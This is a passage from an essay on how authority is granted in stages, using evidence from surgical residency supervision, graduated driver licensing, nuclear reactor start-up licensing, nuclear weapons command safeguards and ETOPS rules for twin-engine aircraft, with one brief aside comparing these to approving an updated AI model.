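Even so, the ratings show why time in training is a poor substitute for assessing each resident. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 186,242 ratings of 9,966 residents. In the third year of training, 52.5 per cent of residents had an average rating of indirect supervision or better for gallbladder operations. Most residents reached that level in the second year for soft tissue infections and in the fourth for colon disease. If every third-year resident were allowed to remove gallbladders with the supervisor outside the room, nearly half would be doing so before their average rating supported it. These ratings show when surgeons come to trust residents, but they don't measure how patients fare afterwards.

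### Operations without the senior surgeon at the table

The largest studies of patients come from Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which treat former members of the US military. Their records show whether the supervising surgeon "scrubbed", meaning washed and gowned to be ready to take part at once.

Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, examined 1,319,020 operations between July 2004 and September 2019. A resident operated without a scrubbed supervisor in 138,750 of them. The researchers paired nearly all of these with operations that a resident and a senior surgeon had done together, matching them on factors including the procedure, the year, and the patient's age and health. The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11), where 1 means no difference. A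 comparison with senior surgeons operating alone also gave 1.03. Oliver and colleagues concluded that efforts to increase residents' autonomy are "both safe and needed".

The comparison does not fully support the conclusion, because supervising surgeons had chosen which operations to leave to residents. *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* (Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied 862,425 non-emergency operations from the same hospitals and years. Operations without a scrubbed supervisor averaged 13.6 on a measure of complexity, against 19.0 for the others. Chest operations made up 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 3.0 per cent of the others, and the residents were somewhat more experienced. Before any adjustment, about 12 patients per 1,000 died when the supervisor had not scrubbed and about 15 when the supervisor had. Because the operations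 and residents differed, these death rates do not show that having a senior surgeon at the table endangers patients.

Matching deals with much of this problem, but it leaves out many cases. Oliver and colleagues could use only 16 per cent of the operations that residents and senior surgeons had done together, because the rest had no counterpart. Their pairs suggest that patients would have done no better if surgeons had scrubbed in on the cases they left to residents. But Kashner and colleagues point out that the pairs cannot show what would happen if surgeons stepped back from the cases they had kept, as they would if residents had more autonomy. The matched result is good evidence that surgeons knew when to step back, but weaker evidence about what residents can do.

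Kashner and colleagues used a statistical model of all the operations to estimate that if the supervising surgeons who scrubbed had not done so, about 2 more patients per 1,000 would have died, on top of the 14.5 who did. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to 4.3. The estimate also depends on the model having accounted for every difference between the two groups, and the pattern varied by specialty. In urology, more patients died when the supervisor had scrubbed. The added risk of operating without a scrubbed supervisor is therefore very uncertain, but the results don't support extending autonomy to every kind of case.

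In 91 per cent of the operations these residents performed without a scrubbed supervisor, the supervisor was still in the operating room, and in the rest the supervisor was nearby and available. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of "Truly Autonomous" Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* cardiac surgery (2026) covers operations without direct supervision, in 803 matched pairs. Despite the matching, consultants did more of the combined and aortic operations, while residents did more of the simpler bypasses. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, a British study of 2026, reports similar results with and without supervision. It attributes this to the careful choice of patients and residents, and warns against leaving all residents unsupervised.

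The results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction* followed patients for an average of 42 months and found that hernias came back no more often when fellows (surgeons in extra specialty training) operated than when senior staff did, but the fellows' patients had higher odds of an unplanned return to the operating room.

Hospitals sometimes give trainees the harder cases. In *Operative Exposure of a Surgical Trainee at a Tertiary Hospital in Kenya*, consultants took part in all the planned operations but left emergency patients, who were the sickest, largely to residents. Staff shortages can reverse the usual progression from easier to harder cases in this way, and a trainee's poor results would then partly reflect how sick the patients were.

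### The cost of too much supervision

The ACGME asks residency programmes to provide excellent care to both residents' current patients and their future ones. These aims can conflict. A senior surgeon who takes over a difficult step protects the current patient, but the resident may then have to perform that step for the first time when nobody is there to take over.

Supervisors have been giving residents less independence in the operating room. In the records that Kashner and colleagues used, the share of residents' operations without a scrubbed supervisor fell from 19 per cent in 2005 to 11 per cent in 2018. *General surgery resident complement and operative autonomy* (Anjaria, Kunac and Oliver, 2022) found declines of 65 to 80 per cent in general surgery at VA hospitals, with the smallest decline where there were the most residents.

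In 2017 George and colleagues published a study of 14 American general surgery programmes. According to *Early Autonomy May Contribute to an Increase in the General Surgical Workforce*, residents in their last six months worked nearly independently, supervised but not helped, in only 33.3 per cent of core operations. The figure is worrying because these residents were about to work alone, but it measures how much freedom supervisors gave them, and some residents could probably have done more than they were allowed to.

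Later evidence is mostly about confidence. *Workload demands, surgical education and training among resident surgeons in Germany* (2026) found that 14.6 per cent of respondents felt prepared for the next stage of their careers, and 74.2 per cent thought they got too little operating experience. In *Surgical confidence when operating among residents in surgery*, more than 90 per cent of 127 residents were confident about removing an appendix or a gallbladder, but fewer than 10 per cent were confident about major operations on the pancreas, liver or oesophagus. American surgeons early in their careers were more positive. *Transition to Independent Surgical Practice and Burnout Among Early Career General Surgeons* found that 80 of 88 considered their operating skills sufficient, although the survey's response rate was only 15 per cent.

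Too little autonomy in training plausibly leaves new surgeons unready, but these surveys cannot show that it does. A better test would follow surgeons into their first years of independent practice and compare their patients' results by how much autonomy the surgeons had in training. The VA studies followed patients for 30 days and did not follow the residents. Research on staged driving licences comes closer to this test because crash records continue after the restrictions end.

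### Three stages of a driving licence

Graduated driver licensing reached the United States in 1996. A learner first drives only with a supervisor. In the intermediate stage, the new driver may drive without one but, depending on the state, may not drive late at night, carry several young passengers, or both. The full licence removes these limits. Apart from the usual tests, drivers move up mainly by reaching a certain age or holding a permit for long enough. Surgical training has been moving away from this reliance on time served.

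The simplest way to study such a law is to compare one state's crashes before and after it, but cars, roads and the amount people drive also change over the years. Researchers can partly allow for these changes by comparing teenagers with adults, whom the law does not affect, and by using many states that changed their laws at different times.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) used a four-step rating of state laws to compare fatal crashes from 1996 to 2007, with drivers aged 30 to 59 as the control. The fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds was 30 per cent lower in states with laws rated "good" than in states with laws rated "poor".

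*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten and colleagues, 2011) covered every state and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. It included older teenagers, so it could show what happens after the restrictions end, which a study that stops at age 17 cannot. According to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's summary, *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, fatal crashes were 26 per cent lower among 16-year-old drivers where graduated licensing was in force, but 12 per cent higher among 18-year-olds.

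### Prevented or postponed?

Only some of the harm seems to have moved to a later age. Masten (2011), in *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, the dissertation behind the article, added up the effects from ages 16 to 19. Over 12 years, special licensing systems for teenagers prevented a net 544 cases of a young driver being involved in a fatal crash, 470 of them through three-stage programmes. The gain was small, at about 45 cases a year. By comparison, almost 5,000 drivers and passengers aged 16 to 19 died on American roads each year in the 2000s.

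These rates are also per head of population, not per mile, so the crash rate at 16 falls if the rules persuade some 16-year-olds not to drive, even if nobody becomes a better driver. Masten's results for individual rules give some reason to suspect that this happened. Holding a learner's permit for 9 to 12 months, a night limit from 11 p.m. and a limit of one teenage passenger were all associated with fewer fatal crashes overall. A required number of hours of supervised practice, the rule most directly concerned with learning, was not. Families may not have driven all the hours they reported, or driving beside a parent may teach too little about driving alone.

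The rise at 18 has two main explanations. Teenagers under restrictions may reach 18 with less experience of driving at night and with friends in the car, and so make their beginners' mistakes later. Others may wait until 18 to get a license. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that most states apply the staged rules only to new drivers under 18, so waiting lets them skip the restrictions. If the first explanation is right, staging would be postponing harm. If the second is right, staging might work well for those who go through it but give others a reason to avoid it.

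Later work has not settled which explanation is right, because its findings fit both. Fell and colleagues also found higher fatal crash rates at 18. Insurance Journal's *Older Teen Drivers Remain High Risk for Crashes Despite Graduated Licensing Laws* (2016) describes a report by state highway safety officials in which fatal crash rates had improved considerably less for drivers aged 18 to 20 than for those aged 15 to 17.

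The best evidence that skipping the stages matters comes from Ohio, but it can't separate the effect of the stages from the effects of driver training and mileage. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, people who got their licence at 18, outside the staged rules, had the highest crash rates in their first two months and their first year, significantly higher than those licensed at 16 or 17. Ohio requires driver training only for applicants under 18, and almost none of the older ones had completed the practical part before getting a licence. The study also had no data on how far anyone drove.

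A state could learn more by applying the staged rules to all new drivers under 21. If teenagers have been waiting to avoid the rules, the rise at 18 should shrink. If they have been missing practice, it should reappear at whatever age the restrictions end.

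## How authority over reactors and nuclear weapons was divided after 1945

The operator of a new American reactor gets permission to run it at full power by completing tests in a fixed order, and waiting does not replace any of them. Authority over nuclear weapons could not be earned this way, because nobody can build up a record of well-judged launches. The United States came to rely instead on locks, orders written in advance, and the requirement that a second person take part.

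### Starting up Vogtle 3

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Vogtle 3, near Augusta, Georgia, was the first Westinghouse AP1000 reactor to run in the United States. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, gained authority in four steps under the NRC's *Combined License, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*. *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024) gives the dates of the last three steps.

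| What the operator may do | What must come first | Date at Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Load fuel and run tests without starting the reactor | Pre-operational tests, and an NRC finding that the plant meets all its acceptance criteria | 3 August 2022 |
| Start the reactor and run it at up to 5 per cent of full power | Written notice that the tests with fuel loaded are complete | 2 March 2023 |
| Go up to 100 per cent, for testing only | Written notice that the low-power tests are complete | 7 March 2023 |
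| Run normally at up to 3,400 megawatts of heat | Written notice that the tests at rising power are complete | 29 July 2023 |

The NRC's main check comes before fuel is loaded into the reactor. Its staff reviewed every notice from Southern Nuclear that an inspection, test or analysis required by the licence was complete. Southern Company then announced in *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) that the plant could move towards loading fuel, with several months of start-up testing to follow.

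A mistake while loading fuel could set off a chain reaction too early. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends monitoring neutrons throughout loading and comparing the readings with predictions made beforehand. It also recommends direct supervision by a senior licensed operator who has no other duties at the time. Operators may follow this guide or use an equivalent approach.

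Next the reactor goes critical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself. Vogtle 3 did so on 6 March 2023. Southern Nuclear reported the next day that it had completed the low-power tests, including a check that cooling water would circulate without pumps. Raising the power took almost five months. Under the NRC guide, operators of this type of reactor should hold at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent power, and designated staff must approve the results at each hold before the power rises again. Southern Nuclear also tested at 90 and 100 per cent.

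The order of the tests matters because plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. If a test reveals a design fault, engineers can repair it more easily while the reactor has run little and built up few radioactive products. But some equipment, such as the valves that must shut off a full flow of steam, can only be tested at high power, so the licence has a stage at which the operator may run at 100 per cent power only for testing. Vogtle 3 first reached full power on 29 May, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2023), two months before Southern Nuclear could run it at that level routinely.

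This promotion rule requires more than a clean record. At each stage, the results must fall within the range engineers predicted, or the operator must otherwise confirm that the equipment works. A loan officer whose first fifty loans are all repaid may have been lucky, but when a reactor's measured response matches the operator's prediction, that is some evidence that the calculations behind the next step are also right.

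### Who approves the next step

After the fuel was loaded, Southern Nuclear ran the tests, judged the results and wrote to the NRC that it had finished. Once it sent the letter, it could start the next stage. The NRC's template for telling its staff about the first of these letters includes a statement that no specific response is required.

So the operator largely judged for itself whether it had qualified for promotion. Tommaso Portinari had likewise valued his own loans at the Medici bank in Bruges, with ruinous results. The NRC was better placed than the Medici because it had fixed the tests in advance and kept inspectors at the plant. Its inspectors must also review the procedures for at least four of the start-up tests and determine whether the operator is checking results against the criteria. If Southern Nuclear exceeded a power limit, it had to report this within 24 hours. The NRC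 still relies on the operator to report honestly on most tests, and an operator that is losing money every day has a reason to count a doubtful result as a pass.

Vogtle 4 went through the same steps. The NRC (2023) authorised fuel loading on 28 July 2023, and technicians began installing 157 fuel assemblies in August (Southern Company, *Milestone is pivotal prior to startup testing and commercial operation*, 2023). Southern Nuclear reported the last tests complete on 26 April 2024. The Unit 3 licence requires some tests only for the first plant of the design, or the first three. Later plants therefore rely partly on evidence from earlier ones, which is reasonable for machines built to one design but would make little sense for loan officers.

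Control room operators also need licences. Southern Nuclear had to have its operator training programme running 18 months before the planned fuel loading date. A candidate must pass a written examination and an operating test, and the NRC issues the licence for a particular plant. Operators must then requalify, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

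### Shoreham stops at 5 per cent

Under an older procedure, the NRC itself decided whether a plant could run above low power. The NRC's old list of plants, *U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, has separate codes for licences to load fuel, run at low power and run at full power.

The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant, about 90 miles east of New York City, in 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, the company loaded fuel in January 1985 and received a licence that July for tests at up to 5 per cent of full power. It then waited almost four years for permission to operate at full power. New York state and Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning because they thought people could not safely leave the area after an accident. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a company write its own evacuation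 plan, on the assumption that local authorities would help in a real emergency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*, an NRC licensing board accepted this reasoning in September 1988.

The commissioners voted 4–0 to grant the full-power licence on 20 April 1989. By then the licence had no practical use, because six weeks earlier the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and promised not to go to full power while shareholders considered the deal. Lochbaum (2012) writes in *Fission Stories #74* that the company spent more than 5 billion dollars on the reactor, which never generated a kilowatt of electricity.

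Better results at 5 per cent power would not have helped, because the dispute was about whether people could get off Long Island. A track record can settle only the questions it is relevant to. The type of combined licence that Vogtle received moves the argument earlier. The NRC issued Unit 4's licence in February 2012, more than ten years before fuel was loaded.

### Always and never

The President wanted nuclear weapons to work every time he ordered their use and never at any other time. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one goal often undermines the other. A crew that can fire within a minute of receiving an order may also be able to fire that quickly without one if it panics. If the crew must first receive a code, an enemy can keep it from firing by cutting the telephone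 line. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that elected civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones.

One safeguard was the two-person rule, which requires a second person to check every act that could damage or arm a weapon. The U.S. Air Force requires both people to be certified under a reliability screening programme, to know the task's safety requirements, and to be able to detect a wrong step promptly. It is a violation for anyone to be alone in a restricted zone with the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happens to the weapon. The rule does not apply in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security, but President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* does not count exercises as emergencies.

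Launching a Titan II missile also required two people. The crew had to turn two keys at the same moment, and *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes an account of how the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevented a lone officer from launching the missile, but not two officers acting together.

### From forbidding to preventing

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some assigned to allied forces. Commanders of units with these weapons had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes an official review that found the arrangements for weapons under American control adequate, but found that "permissive links" would strengthen them.

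A permissive link, later called a permissive action link, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It is meant to stop someone who holds the weapon and has already decided to disobey an order not to fire. The cap on Portinari's lending was only an order, so it depended on his obeying it.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, feared that an ally might seize a nuclear weapon or that a mentally ill soldier might fire one. They stopped sending weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less keen on the locks, arguing that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness.

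The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's decision of 6 June 1962 and the advice behind it, from his science adviser Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single disturbed individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- stopping unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle;
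- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

The available lock was electromechanical and needed a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not be fitted with one quickly, so technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. He did not think they could fully protect a captured weapon, because captors would have time to bypass the lock unless the weapon could destroy itself. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered both American and allied forces and cost about $23 million.

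Wiesner also pointed out that officers at any level of command could hold the number. If the President's staff held it, nobody in the field could use the weapon without them. In an emergency, headquarters could give the number to the American custodian beside the weapon, and control would then be as loose as before. Headquarters could therefore move authority up or down the chain of command by changing who had the number, without touching the weapon.

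Locks do not make misuse impossible either. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the current American policy, defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen.

### Authority that no record can earn

Under the same policy, only the President may authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. An officer may look after missiles for twenty years without an error and rise to command hundreds of people, but he still gains no right to decide on a launch. Most of the staged systems described so far, by contrast, eventually grant independence to those who do well.

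Part of the reason is that an officer's record covers maintenance, drills and obedience, and is little evidence of how the officer would decide in a war. A run of quiet years also cannot prove much about a very rare disaster. But even a perfect test of judgement would not change the rule. Eisenhower told officials in 1958 that war is a political act and that civil authorities must be expected to seek control of it. The objection is to any general making the decision, however competent and loyal.

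The Department of Defense also bars people from two-person teams that could reach a weapon if they have access to the secret category of information on how to bypass its protections. These people have passed strict vetting, but the department does not let the same person have both the knowledge and the opportunity to use it, which is a severe form of separation of duties.

### Orders written for a silent President

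If only one person may order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy can try to kill that person or cut off their communications. Because of this danger, Eisenhower delegated some of his authority in advance. He signed an authorisation on 22 May 1957, and officials revised the detailed instructions between January 1959 and May 1960. Burr (2001) published a partly censored version after the government declassified it.

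The instructions let senior commanders, including those of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and there was no time or no way to reach the President. The attack could be nuclear or conventional, but it had to be against the United States itself or a major American force. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, for example, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons. The authority lasted only until someone could communicate with the President or whoever was acting for him.

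Eisenhower attached other limits. He tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted each commander briefed in person. A record from the National Security Archive shows that he was concerned that commanders should not pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army, without his specific approval. An early version, President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, would have restricted the number and size of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to an attack that officers had authenticated by procedures the President had approved. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled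 before reaching their targets, so at least with bombers there was some time for revocation.

Feaver and Geers explain why written instructions looked better than the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through politicians who might die in the same attack as the President and who mostly know little about nuclear war plans. If command passed automatically from one official to the next, broken communications could leave several people each believing they were in charge. Communications that could survive every possible attack would have been prohibitively expensive. Written instructions cost almost nothing, and the President could make them as narrow as he liked.

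The case against granting authority in advance is at least as serious. Such authority was useless to a commander without the code, so he had to have everything needed to issue an order that looked genuine. Everyone below him would then obey an unauthorised order as readily as a proper one. The locks could still stop a sergeant or an ally, but the safeguard against the commander was his own integrity. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. That would have meant deciding on his own to strike first, which went well beyond authority meant for retaliation.

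Feaver and Geers consider the case for delegating authority to commanders stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles against incoming bombers. Commanders would have only minutes to use them, and most of the explosions would be over the United States and Canada rather than the Soviet Union, which would then be under less pressure to escalate. Arceneaux argues more generally that states endanger stability when they hand the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders early in a crisis.

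Whether to grant authority in advance depends on which seems likelier, a surprise attack that silences the government or a mistaken launch caused by a false warning or a rash commander. No peacetime record could measure either risk well. Based on the declassified papers, I would favour a narrow grant over a broad one whichever risk is greater, and American officials moved that way. By 1968 the plans provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

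The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance authority in 1976. During the Clinton administration, unnamed sources said that elements of it survived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

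## Aircraft and captains gain permission through flight records, 1953 to 2025

Airliner engines run for millions of hours a year, and engine failures, unlike nuclear launches, happen often enough for aviation regulators to measure their rate. Regulators can therefore extend permission once that rate is low enough. They did this most systematically for twin-engined aircraft crossing oceans.

### From 60 minutes to 180

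An airliner with two engines can fly on one, though lower and more slowly. The danger is that the second engine also stops before the crew can land. In 1936 US airlines had to show that a route had landing fields at 100-mile intervals, according to *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The 60-minute rule followed in 1953. Over both land and water, it keeps a twin-engine plane within an hour of an adequate airport, at its speed on one engine in still air, unless the FAA allows more.

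The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean from 1977. Its 1985 circular raised the limit to 120 minutes so that twin-engine aircraft could fly from the United States to Europe, and a second circular in 1988 raised it to 180. The Boeing 767-200ER was the first aircraft approved under the 1985 guidelines, according to *Extended Range Operation of Twin-Engine Commercial Airplanes*. These flights became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

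An airline needs two approvals. One is for the combination of airframe and engine, based on how it has performed in every airline's hands. The other is for the airline itself. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that replaced case-by-case permission, sets out the steps:

| Longest diversion | Introduced | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, all airlines | Airline's own experience |
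|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | No fixed rate at first, about 0.05 from 1988 | 12 months with the same airframe and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific only | 0.02 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes more generally | 2007 | 0.01 | Varies with the area flown |

The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine hours of service before it judged a new combination of aircraft and engine. It could accept fewer, such as when the engine had a long record on another aircraft. It could also shorten the 12 months required of an airline. Under the 1985 circular, each airline had to make a flight observed by FAA staff and show that its crew could cope with losing an engine and losing the electrical power that the engines generate. Crews could demonstrate these emergencies in a simulator before the flight instead of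 during it.

The promotion rule did not include a target rate until 1988. Before that, according to the FAA's 2003 rule proposal, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*, specialists examined the cause of every significant engine problem and made the corrections a condition of approval, adding more as new problems appeared. Airlines objected to modifying aircraft that the FAA had already approved. With a target rate, the FAA could leave an approved design alone as long as the fleet met the target and no unsafe condition appeared.

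Regulators kept the old method alongside the numerical rate. An airframe-engine combination with a rate of 0.05 could start at 120 minutes, but its manufacturer had to list corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Approval applied only to aircraft with those modifications and procedures, which raises the question of whether an AI model's approval should still hold after its developer updates it.

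### The chance of losing both engines

A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours means one shutdown in every 50,000 engine hours. An eight-hour flight on two engines uses 16 engine hours, so about one such flight in 3,100 would have a shutdown.

If the crew then needs the full three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine stops in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. If the failures are independent, the chance that both engines fail is 0.00032 × 0.00006, or about one flight in 52 million. Most diversions would be shorter than three hours, which lowers the risk. But the remaining engine has to work harder, and the FAA's specialists could assume a higher failure rate for it.

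Halving the shutdown rate to 0.01 halves the chance of one shutdown and cuts the chance of two to a quarter, or about one flight in 208 million. Defense Daily calculated that at this rate, with 1,000 such flights a day, an engine would shut down about once a week.

The 1985 circular set a target of no more than one double failure from independent causes in 100 million hours. By the same simple calculation, the later steps meet that target. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion, the risk is 2 × 0.00005 × 2 × 0.00005 per hour of flight, which is exactly the target. At 0.02 and three hours, it is about a quarter of that. So the FAA allowed aircraft 50% more diversion time only when their engines' shutdown rate had fallen by more than enough to offset the added risk.

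For the 2007 rule, the FAA used a model that also included route length. It calculated an index by multiplying route length by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. A route of 5,500 nautical miles with an average diversion distance of 800 nautical miles and a shutdown rate of 0.02 has an index of 1,760. At a rate of 0.01, the airline could fly the same route with an average diversion distance of 3,200 nautical miles and have the same index.

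The FAA concluded that at 0.01, engine reliability no longer needed to limit the diversion time. Other equipment would limit it instead, such as the system that suppresses cargo fires, which works for only a certain number of minutes. A good engine record doesn't show how long that system lasts. The FAA still thought twin-engine aircraft should stay within 180 minutes of an airport where possible, because crews also divert for fires, sick passengers and loss of cabin pressure. In November 2009 the Airbus A330 became the first aircraft approved for 240 minutes, according to EncycloReader.

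### The same mistake on both engines

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failures are independent. If one mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines in one night, the second failure may be almost certain after the first. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one flight in ten million took off with a fatal mistake on both engines, that risk alone would be about five times the risk calculated for independent failures at the 0.02 rate.

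An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics wrongly installed their magnetic chip detectors, small plugs that collect metal particles from the oil. The third engine gave little protection because it had the same fault as the other two. By 2007 the FAA had recorded ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors since 1982.

The FAA's remedy was to separate work on the two engines. One person should not service both at the same time, and airlines must schedule routine work to avoid servicing both engines during the same visit. If an unexpected fault makes that impossible, the airline needs a procedure to prevent the same mistake on both engines, and must verify the work before the aircraft makes an extended flight. FedEx argued that airlines' existing inspections would find such errors. The FAA accepted inspection as one safeguard but did not think it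 was always enough. I find the FAA's position persuasive, because an inspector who misunderstands the procedure as the mechanic did will approve the work on both engines.

Like faulty maintenance, fuel shortages and volcanic ash can affect all of an aircraft's engines at once. In 1983 a Boeing 767 landed without power at Gimli in Canada because staff had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 an Airbus A330 glided to the Azores after its crew failed to realise that a leak was emptying the tanks. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. The FAA considered shared causes, cascading failures and running out of fuel to be the greatest threats on long flights, whatever the number of engines.

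### What happens after a bad year

The FAA tracks shutdowns over a rolling 12 months. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year. It can have seven shutdowns and still be below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. An airline with ten such aircraft accumulates 73,000 hours, so a single shutdown puts it at 0.014, and it stays above the limit for a year even if it has no more shutdowns. A year without shutdowns would also be weak evidence that the small airline's engines are reliable, because it would have almost a one-in-four chance of such a year even if its engines shut down at twice the allowed rate.

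Airlines worried that the FAA would revoke their authority on such thin evidence. The FAA replied that it would not do so solely because of a high shutdown rate. An airline has to investigate each shutdown and report what it is doing about the cause. If several shutdowns have a common cause or point to a systemic fault in the airline's programme, the FAA may shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw approval until the airline has fixed the problem. If the aircraft's design is at fault, punishing one airline may make no sense, and the FAA can instead order changes to every aircraft of that type or withdraw the type's approval.

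Airlines and manufacturers also argued over what should count as a shutdown. Any promotion rule based on a count gives people a reason to argue for a narrower definition. The FAA decided to include cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, even if it then runs normally. It left out engines that relight themselves automatically, and engines that keep running but do not deliver the thrust the pilot wants. The last of these faults can be serious, so the FAA required separate reports of it.

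Engine shutdown rates fell as extended flights became common. Airlines made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA had once thought a shutdown rate of 0.02 was the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 fleets were at 0.01 or lower. It credited better designs and the maintenance ETOPS required. Engines might have improved without ETOPS, but probably more slowly, because under ETOPS a lower shutdown rate gave airlines access to more direct routes.

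### The Boeing 777 starts without a service record

Under this system, an airline that bought a new long-range twin-engine aircraft could not use it on some of the intended routes until other flights had built up the record. For the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the FAA instead accepted a programme of analysis and testing, and approved the design for 180 minutes from the start.

Boeing had to show that the 777 did not have the faults that had caused trouble on its earlier aircraft, and to test technology that was new to the company. The engines and the systems around them went through 3,000 cycles of starting, running at high power and shutting down, because this cycling puts more stress on parts than steady cruising does. Test crews also flew diversions with simulated failures, and people checked that the maintenance instructions worked in practice.

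Some tests came from past failures. In one case, moisture had got into the thin pipes that carry pressure readings to engine controls, then frozen at altitude and disrupted the engines. So aircraft had to stand on the ground in humid and bad weather before long flights at normal cruising altitude. When the FAA wrote this test into its general rules, Boeing asked it to require only high humidity. The FAA refused because heavy rain, snow or extreme cold might reveal an unexpected problem.

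European regulators were more cautious. According to EncycloReader, they limited the 777 to 120 minutes when it entered service in Europe, and airlines there had to fly it for a year without trouble before going to 180. American and European regulators were looking at the same aircraft, so they disagreed about how far a test could replace a year of ordinary use.

Pilots' unions had a related concern when the FAA proposed to make the method permanent. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the test aircraft taken apart for the kind of inspection airlines do during heavy maintenance. The FAA answered that a few hundred hours of test flying would cause too little wear for such an inspection to be useful. This was reasonable, but it also meant the flight tests could not reveal faults that develop slowly. The 3,000-cycle test covered some of these faults. For the rest, the manufacturer had to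 keep tracking and reporting problems after airlines began flying the aircraft.

The FAA adopted the method as a general rule in 2007, citing nearly 20 years of successful ETOPS approvals, most of them for two large manufacturers. Its published shutdown rates do not suggest that early approval was a mistake. But because they combine aircraft approved through testing with those approved through service, they cannot show that testing was as good as a year in service.

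### Automatic landing in fog

A twin-engine aircraft that diverts may have to land in fog, so the 1985 circular counted the ability to land in very poor visibility among the qualifications that could earn an airline up to 15 per cent more diversion time. Regulators also grant permission for such landings in stages.

Pilots approaching through cloud follow a radio beam down to a decision height. If they cannot see the runway or its lights by that height, they must climb away. In Category I, the decision height is at least 200 feet, and the crew normally must be able to see about 550 metres along the runway. Category II allows a decision height as low as 100 feet with about 300 metres of visibility. Category III has a lower decision height or none, and the autopilot normally lands the aircraft.

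At 100 feet an airliner is less than ten seconds from the ground. A pilot who first sees the runway at that height has little time to notice an autopilot fault and take over. For landings in the lowest permitted visibility, the automatic system must therefore be able to complete the landing safely after one of its parts fails.

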